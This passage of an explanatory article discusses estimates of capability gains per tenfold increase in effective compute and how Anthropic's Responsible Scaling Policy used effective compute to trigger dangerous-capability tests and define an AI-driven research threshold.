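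The main evidence for Greenblatt's estimate comes from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a university entrance test, by 1.2 on the LSAT, a law school entrance test, and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which gives roughly one standard deviation per tenfold increase. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were also about one standard deviation apart on programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

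Other comparisons give higher figures. The Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. The correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests up to 6, if training compute is proportional to brain volume. A brain 12% larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and about twenty such increases would make a brain ten times larger. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, partly because other factors may affect both brain size and IQ.

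He calls the whole exercise more speculative and confusing than his usual work, and puts "huge error bars" on the 1.2. An AI's strengths can be very different from a person's, so it may be far beyond human level at some parts of a job and only competitive at others. In some fields, being much better than the best human may add little. Nobody can check a scale based on differences between people once the AI is outside the human range.

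If his estimate held at every level, effective compute growing 27-fold a year, as it has in the past, would add about 1.7 standard deviations a year. If compute instead grew 2-fold a year and efficiency 2.3-fold, the gain would be 0.8 a year. These figures are useful for comparing the two scenarios but too uncertain to predict when any particular ability will arrive.

### A trigger for safety tests

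Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic used effective compute to help decide when a model needed a comprehensive test for dangerous capabilities. A model needed the test if its effective compute, measured on automated tests in risky domains, had increased fourfold since the last model tested this way, or if six months of improvements in post-training and related techniques had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to convert them into effective compute.

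The policy defined effective compute in the usual way, with the baseline model as the reference. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of relevant data, such as code and science, but called the method an open research question. One way to do it would be:

1. Train a series of smaller models with the baseline method and fit a curve relating loss on the chosen data to training compute.
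2. Measure the new model's loss on the same data.
3. Find the compute at which the baseline curve reaches that loss.
4. Divide it by the baseline model's compute. A result of 4 or more triggers the tests.

The measurement would have to be precise. With the corrected constants for Hoffmann's formula, quadrupling the compute removes about 22% of the loss that training can still remove. For a model like Chinchilla, that would lower a total loss of about 1.98 by only about 0.03. A change in the data or in the fitted loss floor could easily hide a difference that small.

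On the capability index, a fourfold increase corresponds to 0.168 × ln(4) ≈ 0.23 units, or about five months of frontier progress at the past rate, so the two triggers were set at similar intervals. The six-month rule was still necessary because a method based on pretraining loss would miss most of what reasoning training added to a model like o1.

An earlier version of the policy also included a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective compute became dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this margin and its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence.

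Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the fourfold trigger among its requirements. Instead, the company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, though the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

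Anthropic still uses effective compute in its definition of a threshold for AI-driven research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow 3-fold a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold a year, or two ordinary years of progress in one. The July version adds that the threshold isn't met if AI merely keeps overall progress steady while other factors slow it down. AI could therefore contribute a great deal to research during a compute slowdown without meeting this part of the definition.

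Applying the definition has involved a lot of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself, but that this assessment was uncertain.
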